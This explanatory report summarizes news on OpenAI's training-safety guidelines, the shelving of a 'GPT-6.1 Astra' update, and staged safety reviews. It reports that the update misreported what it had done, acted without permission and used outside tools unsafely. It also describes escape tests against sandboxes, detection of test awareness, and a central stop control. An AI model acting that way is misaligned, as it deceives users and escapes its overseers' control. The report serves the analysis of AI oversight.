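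IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* summarizes OpenAI's September 28 guidelines on safety documentation for training runs. Under the guidelines, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to find every later use of it, such as generating training data or grading other models. Discovering a misaligned model is a useful trigger for rechecking safety claims, because it could undermine the claims for several other models.

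The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also list what evidence to collect. Developers should track whether models recognize tests, and set levels at which this would block progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity and let partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not deployment inside or outside the company. A developer could follow all of them and still have no rule for what to do when a jailbreak for a released product appears online. Mowshowitz thinks they would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He most wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if something prevents it. The invented company could use the same rule, since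 a blocked attack that nearly worked gives it time to respond before one succeeds.

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Its predecessor had been out for less than a month. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the update was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It did not always tell users the truth about what it had done, acted without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

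OpenAI's earlier evidence that GPT-6 Astra respected restrictions therefore did not apply to the update. But comparing the two models worked well as a trigger, because a decline was a reason to stop. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and do more training on the same base model.

ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision not to release it but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. OpenAI will also decide when a later version is good enough.

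### A review at each stage

In its November 18 account, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, use by its own employees, and release to customers. Advancing to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and the safeguards. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Later, when the model has more access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

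This arrangement handles changes in access well because every move to a new stage requires a new judgment. The account also describes continuing tests in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape the research systems and reach the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop research work with a central control that cuts off a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, so each project doesn't have to build its own off switch. Most of the delay in a future incident would therefore come from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

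Once a model reaches customers, no later stage requires a review, so something else has to prompt one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after deployment, and can draw on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. This permits a reassessment but doesn't require one. To tell whether the claim made at release still holds, a customer would need to know which events oblige OpenAI to check it again, and how soon.
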